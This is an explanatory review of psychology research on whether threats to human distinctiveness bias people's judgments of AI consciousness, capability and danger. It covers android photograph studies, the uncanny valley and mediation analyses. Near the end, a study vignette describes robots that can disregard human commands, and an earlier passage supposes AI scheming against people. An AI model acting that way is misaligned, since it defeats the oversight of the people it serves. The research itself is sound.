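# How threats to human distinctiveness bias judgments about AI minds and risks

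## Human distinctiveness, mind perception and the test for bias

Human distinctiveness is the belief that humans differ from everything else in some important way, usually in how they think, feel or create. Machines can now hold conversations, write software and produce pictures, which are some of the things people once thought only humans could do. Social psychologists use the term distinctiveness threat for the sense that the boundary between one's own group and another is blurring, and some have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes people feel this about humanity as a whole. If so, as well as making them uncomfortable, it could affect whether they think a machine can be conscious, how capable they think it is, and how much harm they expect from it.

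A person can also doubt machine consciousness, or fear machines, simply because the evidence seems to justify it. Whether a motive shaped a judgment is a separate question from whether the judgment is false, and a study that settles one often doesn't settle the other.

### Why groups want to differ

The motive comes from social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979). They assumed that people draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, want this self-image to be good, and judge a group's worth by comparing it with other groups. If so, people should want their own group to differ from other groups in ways that make it look better.

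In the experiments behind this, researchers sorted children or adults into two groups on a trivial pretext, or in one study openly at random. Each person then divided money between anonymous others, knowing only their code numbers and groups. Nobody could gain personally, and the groups had no history of conflict. People still favoured their own group, and this result is very reliable. Fairness also influenced their choices, but they would accept less for their own group if that left the other group further behind.

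An outgroup in this sense must be a relevant comparison, but it need not be hostile or even know that it is an outgroup. Tajfel and Turner expected the pressure to differ to grow as the other group becomes more comparable. They expected this pressure in high-status groups too, once their superior position no longer seems fixed. Few people felt a need to defend humanity against pocket calculators, but a machine that can write a passable love letter is a closer comparison. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people perceived AI systems as an outgroup.

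People unhappy with their group's standing can sometimes leave the group, but they can't leave humanity. This makes another strategy listed by Tajfel and Turner, social creativity, more relevant here. Members protect their group's standing by changing which traits count, or how much they count. The "AI effect", in which people who have read about AI advances rate the traits AI lacks as more essential to being human, would be an example.

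The theory described so far holds that similarity drives people apart, but an equally intuitive rival account holds that people draw the sharpest lines where the real differences are largest. Jetten and Spears (2003), in *The divisive potential of differences and similarities*, traced this account to self-categorisation theory, a later relative of social identity theory, in which groups feel like groups only when they clearly differ. This pattern is called reflective distinctiveness because the line reflects an existing difference. In reactive distinctiveness, too much similarity prompts people to restore the difference. If distinctiveness is reflective, people should separate themselves most firmly from a machine like a warehouse robot, and less firmly as machines grow more like them. If it is reactive, growing similarity should make them separate themselves more firmly.

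The evidence from human groups is mixed. *Intergroup distinctiveness and differentiation* (Jetten, Spears and Postmes, 2004) pooled 60 tests of how similarity between groups affects differentiation and found an overall effect that did not differ reliably from zero. The direction of the effect depended on what researchers measured. Similar groups differentiated more in behaviour, as the reactive account predicts, but dissimilar groups differentiated more in judgments. Of the four conditions examined, only how strongly people identified with their group dependably changed the result. Strong identifiers differentiated more when the groups were similar, and weak identifiers did the reverse. An earlier paper, *Defining dimensions of distinctiveness* (1998), had proposed a compromise in which groups differentiate most when they are similar enough to compare but different enough to count as two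 groups.

Nearly all the outcomes at issue for AI are judgments, including ratings of a machine's mind, and on judgment measures the pooled results went against the reactive account. The research on human groups therefore does not, on average, support expecting a large, general reactive effect on beliefs about machines. An effect concentrated among people who care a good deal about being human would fit that research much better.

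Wanting to be distinct is not quite the same as wanting to be superior. In *Self and Social Identity*, Ellemers, Spears and Doosje (2002) distinguished threats to a group's value from threats to its distinctiveness, and argued that committed members will sometimes accept an unflattering identity to keep a separate one. Their example is a group of Polish students who identified strongly with their nationality and described several clearly negative traits as typically Polish. By the same logic, a person might happily accept that humans are moodier and more error-prone than machines, as long as humans remain distinct from them.

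### The minds people see in machines

People distinguish humans from machines mostly by the mind. "The hallmark of humanity is our minds," wrote Gray and Wegner (2012) in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, a paper on why humanlike robots unsettle people. Researchers therefore need to measure mind perception, which is the attribution of minds to other beings, whether or not those beings have them.

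The standard measure of mind perception goes back to *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The researchers collected 2,399 completed online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a family dog, a man in a vegetative state, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey asked respondents to compare pairs of characters on a single capacity, such as whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee. The surveys covered 18 capacities, and the researchers looked for those whose ratings rose and fell together across characters.

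Two clusters emerged. Experience, the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, joy and several more. Agency, the capacity to think, plan and act, included self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought. Consciousness fell in the experience cluster, so under this grouping, people who deny that a machine feels anything are also close to denying that it is conscious.

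Experience accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for only 8%, and 13 characters are a small sample for a general map of minds. Agency is still worth treating as a separate dimension because it predicts different judgments than experience does. Judgments of how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated far more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). Judgments of how painful it would be to harm the character correlated far more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26).

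*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful recent study of how much agency and experience people attribute to machines. It was preregistered, meaning the researchers publicly fixed their hypotheses and analyses beforehand. Each of 975 US adults saw short descriptions and pictures of about 13 entities, drawn from a set of 14 AIs and 12 other entities. Participants rated these from 0 to 100 on two questions about agency (making plans and working towards goals, exercising self-control) and two about experience (feeling pain, feeling pleasure). Further pairs of questions covered moral agency (whether an entity can act well or badly, and so deserve blame) and moral patiency (whether others can wrong it).

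| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Lowest non-AI | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4.0 (rock) | 21.9 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 39.4 (Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy) | 93.7 |
| Experience | 3.6 (plate) | 4.9 (Roomba, a vacuum cleaner) | 16.9 (Jennie) | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | 9.3 (plate) | 23.2 (Roomba) | 54.6 (Tesla's Full Self-Driving car) | 94.3 |
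| Moral patiency | 11.7 (rock) | 18.4 (Roomba) | 35.9 (Jennie) | 95.4 |

People attributed some agency to machines but almost no experience. Cicero's rated agency did not differ reliably from a toddler's. ChatGPT ranked around the middle of the AIs on agency, but its rated capacity for pain and pleasure did not differ reliably from a rock's. Jennie, a robot built to whimper and nuzzle, still ranked well below an ant on experience.

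The agency figures may already be dated, since Ladak and colleagues published them before the AI agents of 2026. The experience figures seem to have moved less. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US participants similar questions about the AI systems they use, and 66% rated both pain and pleasure at zero. Other surveys have found that people attribute much more mind to AI, and *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) contrasts the rock-level ratings with findings that a majority may see real mental states, or even consciousness, in AI. Differences in the questions plausibly explain part of this conflict, since someone can think there is a small chance that a chatbot is conscious and still rate its capacity for pain near zero.

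Low ratings like these are not evidence of bias by themselves, since a person with no stake in human uniqueness could rate a vacuum cleaner just as low. But they make bias harder to detect. If two thirds of a sample already give a rating of zero, a threat can lower only the remaining third's ratings, so a study may find no effect on ratings of experience because most of them had no room to fall.

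### What counts as bias

The word "bias" needs a definition that researchers can test without first knowing the truth about machine minds. A workable one goes like this. Take two groups of people, formed at random. Give both the same evidence about the machine. Put one group under a distinctiveness threat and leave the other alone. Then

bias = average judgment under threat − average judgment without threat.

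If the difference is reliably larger or smaller than zero, something other than the evidence moved the judgment.

A test for bias must vary the threat to human distinctiveness without changing the evidence relevant to people's judgments, which is hard to do. Suppose one group sees a metal robot, another sees a robot with skin and eyelashes, and the second group rates its robot as more dangerous. The lifelike robot may well be more threatening to human uniqueness, but it may also look newer, more expensive and more capable, which are fair reasons to expect more danger from it. The difference in ratings could therefore be a reasonable response to the evidence.

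Psychologists have come close to that with human groups. Falomir-Pichastor and Hegarty (2014), in *Maintaining distinctions under threat*, studied belief in the theory that biology determines sexual orientation. They suspected that some heterosexual men hold this belief because it clearly distinguishes them from gay men. In one experiment, Swiss students read invented survey results showing that most fellow students supported either equal rights for gay people or discrimination against them. Men with high gender self-esteem endorsed the biological theory more after reading that most students supported equality, even though students' views on rights have no bearing on genetics.

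These men may have been just going along with a tolerant majority, since many people regard the biological theory as friendly to gay people. Falomir-Pichastor and Hegarty tested this in a further experiment comparing two tolerant messages, one stressing equality and one stressing group differences. If the men were conforming, both messages should have increased their endorsement of the biological theory. Men with heterosexist attitudes endorsed it more after the equality message, which played down the distinction between the groups. The samples were small (the analysis of the first experiment included only 23 men), so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The work is useful as a model for research on machines because of its design.

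It also shows that people's motives for believing something are little evidence of whether it is true. Most lesbian and gay people also endorse the biological theory, for reasons of their own, but whether it is correct depends on genetics and development, not on why some people believe it. Similarly, even if threat leads people to deny that chatbots are conscious, chatbots may still not be conscious.

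We also can't tell from the gap which group is more accurate. Suppose a chatbot can solve 60 out of 100 problems, and people under threat guess 50 while people without threat guess 75. The threat has shifted the guesses by 25 points, which is a large bias on the definition above, but the threatened group is off by 10 and the unthreatened group by 15. Unthreatened people may have leanings of their own, such as anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that are not human. Threat might also make people examine the chatbot more carefully.

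Showing that a belief is motivated does change how far other people should rely on it. When a large majority denies that machines can feel, an observer might treat the agreement as evidence, assuming that many people have considered the question independently. If a shared wish produced much of the agreement, it is weaker evidence, and the observer has to return to the direct evidence about whether machines can feel.

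### What the motive predicts

If people are protecting a boundary between humans and machines, the simplest way to do so is to deny machines the traits that would put them on the human side. People should therefore attribute less consciousness and capability to machines when human distinctiveness is threatened, much as meat-eaters tend to play down the minds of the animals they eat. Ratings of machines' capacity for experience are already close to zero, so a drop should be easier to detect in ratings of agency and capability.

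It is harder to predict how the motive to protect human distinctiveness affects perceived danger. A perceived danger can be an identity threat, to what a group is or stands for, or a realistic threat, to its jobs, safety or resources. A machine that looks or talks like a person blurs the boundary between humans and machines, and people who feel this may come to see it as hostile. The experiments with photographs of lifelike androids are based on this idea, which predicts that perceived danger rises with human likeness. But someone can also protect the boundary by insisting that a language model merely shuffles words. This makes the model seem harmless, because something that cannot plan could not scheme against people. For that person the motive lowers perceived danger, including dangers that may be real.

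If a threat to human distinctiveness can either raise or lower the perceived danger of AI, it could be used to explain any result after the fact. Researchers can avoid this by measuring perceived danger and attributed capability in the same people. If people respond to the threat by denying AI's capabilities, perceived danger should fall only where attributed capability also falls. A fall in perceived danger alone would refute this explanation.

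A second check is to compare people by how strongly they identify as human. Identification was the only dependable moderator in the pooled studies of human groups, so a distinctiveness motive should show most strongly among people who identify most. There would be no reason to expect that pattern if people were simply inferring danger from a machine's evident abilities.

Some judgments of danger need no motive to explain them. In the ratings by Ladak and colleagues, Cicero, a board-game program, had the highest perceived agency of any AI, yet people attributed more moral agency to it than to only two of the other 13. They attributed the most to the self-driving car. The researchers suggested that the severity of the harm a machine could do explained the difference. A car can kill someone, unlike a board-game program, and that is a good reason to treat them differently.

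### Weighing the evidence

A correlation is the weakest evidence for a motive. Falomir-Pichastor and Hegarty first found that, among 44 heterosexual men, those whose idea of masculinity excluded gay men believed more in the biological theory of sexuality. They found no such link among 37 women. This is suggestive, but a conservative upbringing or a particular biology teacher might have produced both attitudes. Studies in which people who feel threatened by AI also rate it as mindless have the same weakness.

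Mediation analysis is a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans*. They asked 446 people to consider surgery by a human specialist, a specialist with AI assistance or an autonomous AI system, and told everyone that the robots were as accurate as the surgeons. Willingness to accept the operation fell from 4.47 on a five-point scale for the human to 3.40 for the autonomous system. They also asked how nervous, worried and afraid people felt.

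Anxiety was 0.649 points higher after reading about the autonomous system than after reading about the surgeon, and each extra point of anxiety was associated with 0.285 fewer points of willingness. Multiplying these figures gives an effect through anxiety of −0.185, or 17.3% of the total drop of 1.068 in willingness. Something other than anxiety accounts for the other 83% or so.

The evidence that the description raised anxiety is stronger than the evidence that anxiety led people to refuse the robot. Each person read a randomly assigned description, so the description caused the rise in anxiety. But anxiety itself was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the refusals. People who already distrusted machines may have felt more anxious and also refused more often, in which case calming them would not have changed their decisions. Or they may have decided against the robot first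 and then reported anxiety consistent with that decision. The statistical result would be the same whether or not anxiety caused the refusals.

Zhou and colleagues called their mediator intergroup anxiety, but people can be nervous about unsupervised robot surgery without having a view about humanity as a group. In a second experiment, with 330 people and AI diagnosis, they measured four kinds of threat separately. Worry about privacy mediated 26.9% of the effect. Threat to the group's values and beliefs, the closest of the four to identity threat, did not reliably mediate any of it. However, they measured that threat with a single question about whether AI medicine threatens the country's health care system, so the result is not good evidence against the distinctiveness account.

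Manipulating the threat is a stronger test because participants are assigned to feel it at random. An experimenter might reassure half the participants that humans remain special, while telling everyone the same things about the machine. If the reassured half then attribute more mind to it, prior distrust cannot explain the gap, because random assignment spreads distrust evenly across both halves. The experimenter still has to check that the reassurance changed the sense of threat, and did not just improve people's mood or give them a new argument about machines.

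None of this shows whether people's judgments are accurate. To test that, researchers need judgments they can score against a known answer, and the best design would also manipulate the threat to human distinctiveness. Scoring alone can reveal an error but not its cause. For example, people may underrate a chatbot because they last tried one two years ago. I rank scoring highest only when it adds to evidence about the motive.

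Judgments about capability can be scored this way because a model either solves a problem or fails. Some forecasts of harm can also be scored once their dates pass, although the gravest can only be resolved when it is too late to learn from them. Judgments about AI consciousness cannot currently be scored. Comșa (2026) argues in *AI and Consciousness* that whether AI systems can be conscious is currently an intractable question, since no theory of consciousness is generally accepted and the same system can qualify as conscious under one theory but not another. An experiment could therefore show that threat lowers the consciousness people attribute to machines, and by how much, without showing whether it moved their judgments towards the truth or away from it.

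## Photographs of lifelike robots and judgments of danger

If machines seem dangerous because they blur the line between humans and machines, robots that could pass for human should worry people most. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten tested this prediction with photographs in *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (2016). They likened androids, robots built to copy the human body, to impostors. Groups often react harshly to people who falsely claim to belong, such as a professed vegetarian who eats meat, partly because impostors blur the group's boundary. An android doesn't choose to pass as human, but the researchers expected people to see it as diluting human identity in a similar way.

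In the first study, 182 Italian adults, about half of them women, each saw two photographs of one robot. Some saw a mechanical robot, such as a snake-like machine or a four-legged explorer from the Fukushima nuclear plant. Others saw a humanoid, which had a head and limbs but was obviously a machine, and the rest saw an android. In a pilot study, 24 people had rated how much the robots resembled a human figure. The androids averaged 6.51 out of 7, the humanoids 3.76 and the mechanical robots 1.10.

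Participants then rated four statements about damage to humans on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). "The robot seems to lessen the value of human existence" describes an identity threat, while "I think the robot will soon control humans" is closer to a realistic threat. The other two were about the robot being used for evil and damaging relations between people. The researchers averaged all four ratings, so their measure of danger mixes both kinds of threat.

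| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Mechanical | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to humans (first study) | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Agency (first study) | 2.50 | 2.89 | 3.17 |
| Experience (first study) | 1.35 | 1.80 | 2.39 |
| Blurring of the boundary (second study) | 1.73 | 2.72 | 4.47 |
| Damage to humans (second study) | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |

People saw androids as more damaging than humanoids or mechanical robots, while the difference between humanoids and mechanical robots fell just short of statistical significance. On average, people who saw an android still disagreed that it would damage humanity (4 was the scale's neutral point), but less firmly than people who saw a snake robot.

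Participants also attributed more agency and experience to androids than to mechanical robots. If they were protecting the human boundary by denying minds to machines, they might have done the opposite. The ratings show no sign of such denial, but they don't rule it out, because a human face may suggest a mind, and participants might have attributed even more mind to the androids if they had felt no threat.

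### The mediation arithmetic

Ferrari and colleagues next asked whether the robots' human appearance accounted for the differences in perceived damage. Their mediator was the average of three ratings, including "I could easily mistake the robot for a real person". They numbered the robot types 0 (mechanical), 1 (humanoid) and 2 (android), and used regression to estimate these quantities:

- Each step up in robot type raised perceived damage by 0.51 points. This is the total effect.
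- Each step raised rated human appearance by 1.84 points.
- With robot type held constant, each extra point of human appearance went with 0.39 more points of perceived damage.

The indirect effect, which is the part that runs through appearance, is 1.84 × 0.39, or about 0.72. The paper gives it as 0.71, presumably because the researchers multiplied before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 1.2. The direct effect is whatever remains of the total:

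direct effect = total effect − indirect effect = 0.51 − 0.71 = −0.20.

The paper prints this figure as +0.20. In linear regressions on the same people, the direct and indirect effects must add up to the total effect. A direct effect of +0.20 would require a total of 0.91, so a minus sign is evidently missing. The error doesn't change the researchers' conclusion, because with a standard error of 0.19 the direct effect isn't distinguishable from zero with either sign.

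The correct sign affects how to read the result. Zhou and colleagues could express the effect through anxiety as a share of the total effect because their direct and indirect effects had the same sign. Here the indirect effect is about 140% of the total, so it can't be read as a share. Taken literally, the estimates mean that a more humanlike type of robot would seem slightly less damaging if it looked no more human than a less humanlike type. Hardly anyone in the study could judge that. Robot type alone explains about 63% of the variation in the appearance ratings, so the regression has little information for separating the effects of type and appearance.

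The mediating role of appearance is also unsurprising, because the researchers had picked robots that differed in how human they looked. The appearance ratings mostly confirm that they succeeded. The analysis doesn't explain why a human appearance should seem damaging, but it offers some evidence against one explanation, that lifelike robots seem dangerous because people think they can feel. The experience people attributed to the robots did not reliably predict perceived damage once the researchers accounted for robot type. But even the androids averaged only 2.39 out of 7 on experience, and ratings bunched near the bottom of a scale can't predict much.

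### Measuring the blurred boundary

In a second study, the researchers asked 51 psychology students at the University of Trento, 49 of them women, to rate all three types of robot. The researchers added three statements to measure distinctiveness threat, including "This type of robot blurs the boundaries between human beings and machines".

Students thought androids blurred the human-machine boundary most and would do the most damage. The damage rating for androids was 4.16, just above neutral, but the difference isn't reliable in a sample this small. With robot type and blurring in the same model, blurring still predicted perceived damage. The effect of robot type shrank but remained reliable, so blurring explains only part of that effect.

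Before they saw any photographs, the students completed a questionnaire measuring how highly they regard humanity. If the distinctiveness account is right, lifelike robots should have a stronger effect on people with high scores. Ferrari and colleagues didn't find this pattern, and they mention in a footnote that the scores did not change any of their findings. However, 51 people are too few to detect anything but a large difference of this kind, and regarding humans highly isn't quite the same as identifying strongly as human.

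### Three follow-up studies

Müller, Gao, Nijssen and colleagues repeated the design in *I, Robot* (2021) with students recruited through Radboud University in the Netherlands. Their three studies had 55, 60 and 67 participants, each of whom rated 12 robots one at a time. The third study used new photographs.

The path from appearance to perceived danger replicated well. In all three studies, blurring of the boundary mediated the difference in perceived damage between every pair of robot types. Human appearance mediated the difference in blurring in eight of the nine comparisons, all except the one between mechanical and humanoid robots in the third study.

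This replication also addressed a weakness in the original photographs. Ferrari and colleagues had shown close-ups of the faces of humanoids and androids, but the mechanical robots had no faces, so people might have been responding to the close-up of a face. In the third study by Müller and colleagues, every photograph showed a full body against the same background, and androids still seemed more damaging because they seemed to blur the boundary between humans and machines.

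The researchers describe the mediation through blurring as "full", meaning that no reliable direct effect remained. This finding is weaker than "full" suggests, because they used 99% confidence intervals to guard against false positives, and wider intervals make a real direct effect easier to miss, especially with about 60 people.

In the second and third studies, Müller and colleagues also tested whether attributing minds to the robots blurs the boundary. The results were inconsistent, with agency or experience mediating the difference in blurring in only four of 12 comparisons, just one of them in the second study. They suggest that participants may not have been convinced by still photographs that the robots had minds, or that the samples may have been too small to detect a weaker effect.

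People who attributed more mind to a robot tended to see it as more damaging. The researchers calculated 12 correlations between perceived damage and either agency or experience. All were positive, from 0.13 to 0.49, but only seven were statistically significant. A threat to human distinctiveness isn't needed to explain this association, since a robot that can plan could do more harm than one that can't.

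### Why a motive is hard to infer

Across the five studies by the two teams, people consistently rated lifelike robots as more dangerous. This is good evidence that appearance affects the ratings, at least among young Europeans looking at photographs, but much weaker evidence that people are defending human distinctiveness.

One difficulty is that the questions overlap. Someone who agrees that the differences between humans and machines are becoming "flimsy" has already partly agreed that a robot lessens the value of human existence, so a strong statistical link between the two answers may show only that people interpreted the questions in similar ways. Ferrari and colleagues partly address this by reporting a similar pattern for each of the four damage statements, including the one about robots taking control, which overlaps less with the questions about blurring.

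A general dislike of the androids could also produce the link. Müller and colleagues' mediation analysis used differences within each person, so the link can't simply reflect some students giving high ratings to everything. But a student who finds only the android photographs creepy may agree more with every negative statement about androids, whether it concerns blurring or damage.

Participants may also have been responding sensibly to the photographs. One damage statement was that the robot could easily be used for evil, "to fool, to harm, etc." A robot that people can mistake for a human is better suited to fooling them than a wheeled machine is. Changing the photograph therefore changed the evidence about danger as well as any threat to human distinctiveness, and none of the five studies manipulated the threat separately.

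In four of the five studies, nearly all the participants were students aged about 17 to 24, and at least 202 of the 233 were women. In the other study, which had a more balanced sample, women rated robots in general as more damaging than men did (2.91 against 2.44). The average level of concern in the student samples is therefore a poor guide to the wider public's, though the makeup of the samples doesn't by itself explain why the students rated androids above other robots.

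Photographs may also give a misleading idea of how people react in person. Ferrari and colleagues cite an observational study in which 24 people met an android called Geminoid HI-1, and 45 of 70 comments included some positive feelings.

### The uncanny valley and its rival explanations

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like artificial figures more the more humanlike the figures look, but that this liking drops sharply when the figures look almost human. He called this drop the uncanny valley. He thought liking recovers only when a figure becomes indistinguishable from a healthy person.

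There is good evidence that some near-human figures unsettle people. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) pooled 247 effects from 72 studies and found a large average difference of 1.01 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that null results have gone unpublished. Without the least precise quarter or so of the effects, the average fell to 0.68, which is still substantial.

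It is less clear how often this happens with real robots. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) pooled 49 studies of actual robots, with 3,556 participants, and excluded material such as distorted faces and computer-generated characters. People liked robots more as they seemed more human, until the increase levelled off. The researchers found no drop, but hardly any of the robots scored above 3.5 out of 5 for human likeness, so they could neither confirm nor reject an uncanny valley. On this evidence, moderately humanlike robots don't generally put people off, and any distinctiveness threat strong enough to reduce liking would have to begin with robots closer to androids.

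Distinctiveness threat is only one of many proposed explanations for the valley. Others include:

- *Category ambiguity*: people find it unpleasant when they can't tell whether something is human or a machine, or alive or dead.
- *Violated expectations*: a human appearance leads people to expect human behaviour, so stiff or mechanical movement is jarring. Still photographs can't show movement, so this explanation fits the android studies less well.
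- *Configural processing*: people perceive a face as a whole and are very sensitive to the spacing of its features, so slight errors in a realistic face look disturbing.
- *Threat avoidance*: an odd-looking body resembles a sick or dead one, and people evolved to keep away from sources of infection.

None of these explanations requires people to care whether humans are special. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, compared nine classes of explanation in one experiment with 136 people, using distorted faces, altered pictures of cats and houses, and other images. Configural processing predicted eight of the nine significant effects, and category ambiguity predicted three. They caution that these counts depend partly on which hypotheses they chose to test. They didn't include threats to human identity, so the experiment doesn't show how well the distinctiveness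 account would have predicted the results.

Studies that used animal images are more informative about that account. Diel and colleagues found 18 effects from such studies, all significant and averaging 1.94 standard deviations. A distorted picture of a cat can be very unsettling, but it doesn't blur the line between humans and machines. Distinctiveness threat therefore can't explain uncanny feelings in general, although it could still add to them when the figure is a robot.

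A defender of the distinctiveness account could fairly reply that finding a cat creepy is different from expecting a robot to damage humanity, but the two reactions may be hard to separate in a questionnaire. In earlier research that Diel and colleagues reviewed, ratings of figures as "uncanny" and "eerie" clustered with ratings of threat. So an android could look creepy because its face is slightly wrong, and the creepiness could raise its rating for danger.

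The measure of blurring doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, because none of its three statements was about whether participants minded the blurring. One statement was about wondering how robots and humans differ. A person confused by a photograph would agree with it, as category ambiguity predicts, and so would a person who feels that human uniqueness is under attack.

The explanations make different predictions about a robot that looks exactly human. Such a robot should cause no unease if the unease comes from small visual errors, but it should be the most threatening kind if the unease comes from the loss of human distinctiveness, provided people know it is a robot. Researchers could test this by showing everyone a photograph of the same real person and telling half of them that it is a robot. The face could not then explain any difference in perceived danger. However,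 people told that it was a robot would also learn that robotics had advanced further than they thought, which is a reasonable ground for concern.

### Willingness to work with humanlike AI

If human likeness were threatening in general, it should also make people reluctant to work with AI. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (Yan, 2026) reports six studies that test this with 1,128 Chinese participants. Some participants read a more human or more mechanical description of an AI teammate, some imagined an AI teammate, and some saw a photograph of a robot.

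Humanlike cues increased willingness to collaborate in four of the six studies. For example, people were more willing to work with an "intelligent collaboration partner" named Archie than with a "collaboration tool" labelled HAP (4.37 against 3.92 on a seven-point scale). Making AI seem more human therefore doesn't reliably put people off. The cues could still have posed a threat, because they often came with other appealing traits. In two of the studies, participants imagined a humanlike partner that was also more emotional, communicative and adaptable than the mechanical one.

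The study with photographs comes closest to the android experiments. Each of 178 people saw one of 12 robots, six of them more humanlike and six less so. Average willingness was 3.90 for the humanlike robots and 4.15 for the others, a difference small enough to be chance. People did rate the humanlike robots as less competent (3.70 against 4.16), as one would expect if people protect human distinctiveness by denying ability to machines. However, the photographs also differed in other ways, such as what the robots seemed designed to do.

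Yan then looked at how much participants felt that robots threatened human uniqueness. Among people one standard deviation above the average on this measure, willingness was 0.72 points lower for humanlike robots than for the others. Among people one standard deviation below the average, it was 0.20 points higher, which is not reliably different from zero. At first sight, this seems to fit the distinctiveness account, in which human likeness puts off only the people who feel that robots threaten human uniqueness.

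The order of the questions undermines that reading. Participants saw the robot, said how willing they were to work with it, rated its warmth and competence, and only then answered the questions about uniqueness. People who already worried about human uniqueness may have rejected the humanlike robots for that reason. But an unsettling photograph may have made people worry about human uniqueness, or turning down a robot may have made it easier to agree that robots are a threat. Yan acknowledges all three possibilities and concludes that telling them apart would require measuring the concern beforehand or manipulating it independently.

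## Machines said to feel or to act on their own

A lifelike robot might unsettle people because of how it looks, or because its looks make them suspect that it has a mind. To separate these explanations, researchers can show everyone the same figure and change only what they say about its mind, or they can describe a machine in words without showing a figure. Both methods also let them compare a machine said to have experience (it feels) with one said to have agency (it makes plans and acts on them).

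### A computer that feels hunger

In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner first tested how a robot's appearance affects people. They recruited 120 people at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and showed them a 12-second video of Kaspar, a lifelike robot from the University of Hertfordshire. Some saw its face, while others saw it only from behind, with its wiring showing. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who saw the face felt more uneasy (1.77 against 1.32) and rated Kaspar as more able to feel pain and fear (1.71 against 1.30). They didn't rate it as more able to plan or control itself.

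Kaspar's face and its apparent capacity to feel went together, so either could have caused the unease. In their next experiment, the researchers instead gave 45 people a written description of a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. Some read that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful, some that it could feel a form of "hunger, fear and other emotions", and the rest that it could plan ahead, control itself and act independently.

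| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Ordinary computer | Computer that can act | Computer that can feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unease | 1.22 | 1.36 | 3.27 |
| Perceived agency | 1.83 | 3.97 | 1.83 |
| Perceived experience | 1.03 | 1.03 | 4.53 |

The computer that could feel made people much more uneasy than the ordinary one, by over four standard deviations, while the computer that could act made them hardly more uneasy. The average effect in pooled studies of the uncanny valley is about one standard deviation. With about 15 people per group, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Participants could also have guessed the expected answer, since the questionnaire described a hungry, frightened computer and then asked if they felt "creeped out". Still, a machine with no face or body can evidently unsettle people, so appearance can't be the whole explanation for their unease.

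Gray and Wegner attribute the unease to violated expectations. People assume that computers don't feel, so a computer that does feel disturbs them. If this is right, a person who doesn't feel should be disturbing too. The researchers showed 44 people a picture of a man and described him as normal, as unable to plan or make goals, or as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear. Unease averaged 1.88 for the normal man, 1.98 for the man who couldn't plan and 2.88 for the man who couldn't feel.

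This result fits violated expectations more easily than distinctiveness threat, because a man without feelings is not a machine that threatens humanity's special place. The distinctiveness account could also explain it if people are unsettled by anything that blurs the boundary between humans and machines, including a man who is too much like a machine. But it would then make nearly the same predictions as the expectations account, and these experiments could not distinguish between them.

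Another result also counts against the distinctiveness explanation. The researchers had 28 other people rate how well words for agency and words for experience characterise typical humans and typical computers. The raters thought both kinds of word applied far more to humans, by about the same margin. If threats to distinctiveness caused the unease, a machine that plans should therefore be about as unsettling as one that feels. Gray and Wegner reply that people's emotional expectations may differ from what they say when rating words, which is possible but hard to check.

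Later work has also found that machines said to feel unsettle people more than machines said to act on their own. In *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with descriptions of a new generation of robots. People found robots that could feel the eeriest, followed by robots that could plan and control themselves, and then robots that were mere tools. This suggests that agency can be unsettling too, though Gray and Wegner's groups were probably too small to detect that effect.

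### The same conversation from people or software

Stein and Ohler (2017), in *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, used a virtual reality headset to show 92 people the same recorded scene, in which two digital characters had an emotional, sympathetic conversation. Only the researchers' description of the scene varied. They said that the characters were controlled by either human users or a computer, and that the conversation either followed a script or came from the characters' own choices.

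People found the characters eerier when they believed the sympathy came from autonomous AI. The groups didn't differ reliably in how humanlike or attractive they found the characters, so perceived looks don't explain the result. Stein and Ohler call this an "uncanny valley of mind" and discuss threatened human distinctiveness as a possible reason.

Although every group got the same recording, people in the autonomous AI group also learned that software could now comfort someone without a script, which would have been surprising news in 2017. A person who didn't care whether humans are special could still find that eerie, or worry about what such software might talk people into.

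The results for the human characters suggest a simpler explanation, which is that people find it eerie when their expectations are violated. Stein and Ohler found that these characters seemed eerier when their sympathy was scripted than when it was spontaneous. People expect a friend's sympathy to be spontaneous and a computer's to be scripted, and in both cases the reverse was eerier. The feeling computer and the unfeeling man fit the same pattern, and neither set of results requires that people were defending humanity.

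### Robots that disobey or outperform people

Two experiments from a group at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand measured how much harm people expected, which is different from how unsettled they felt. The experiments used separate questions for realistic threat (to jobs, safety and resources) and identity threat (to human uniqueness).

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed people in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group rated robots in general as a greater threat of both kinds, had more negative attitudes towards robots, and were more opposed to robotics research.

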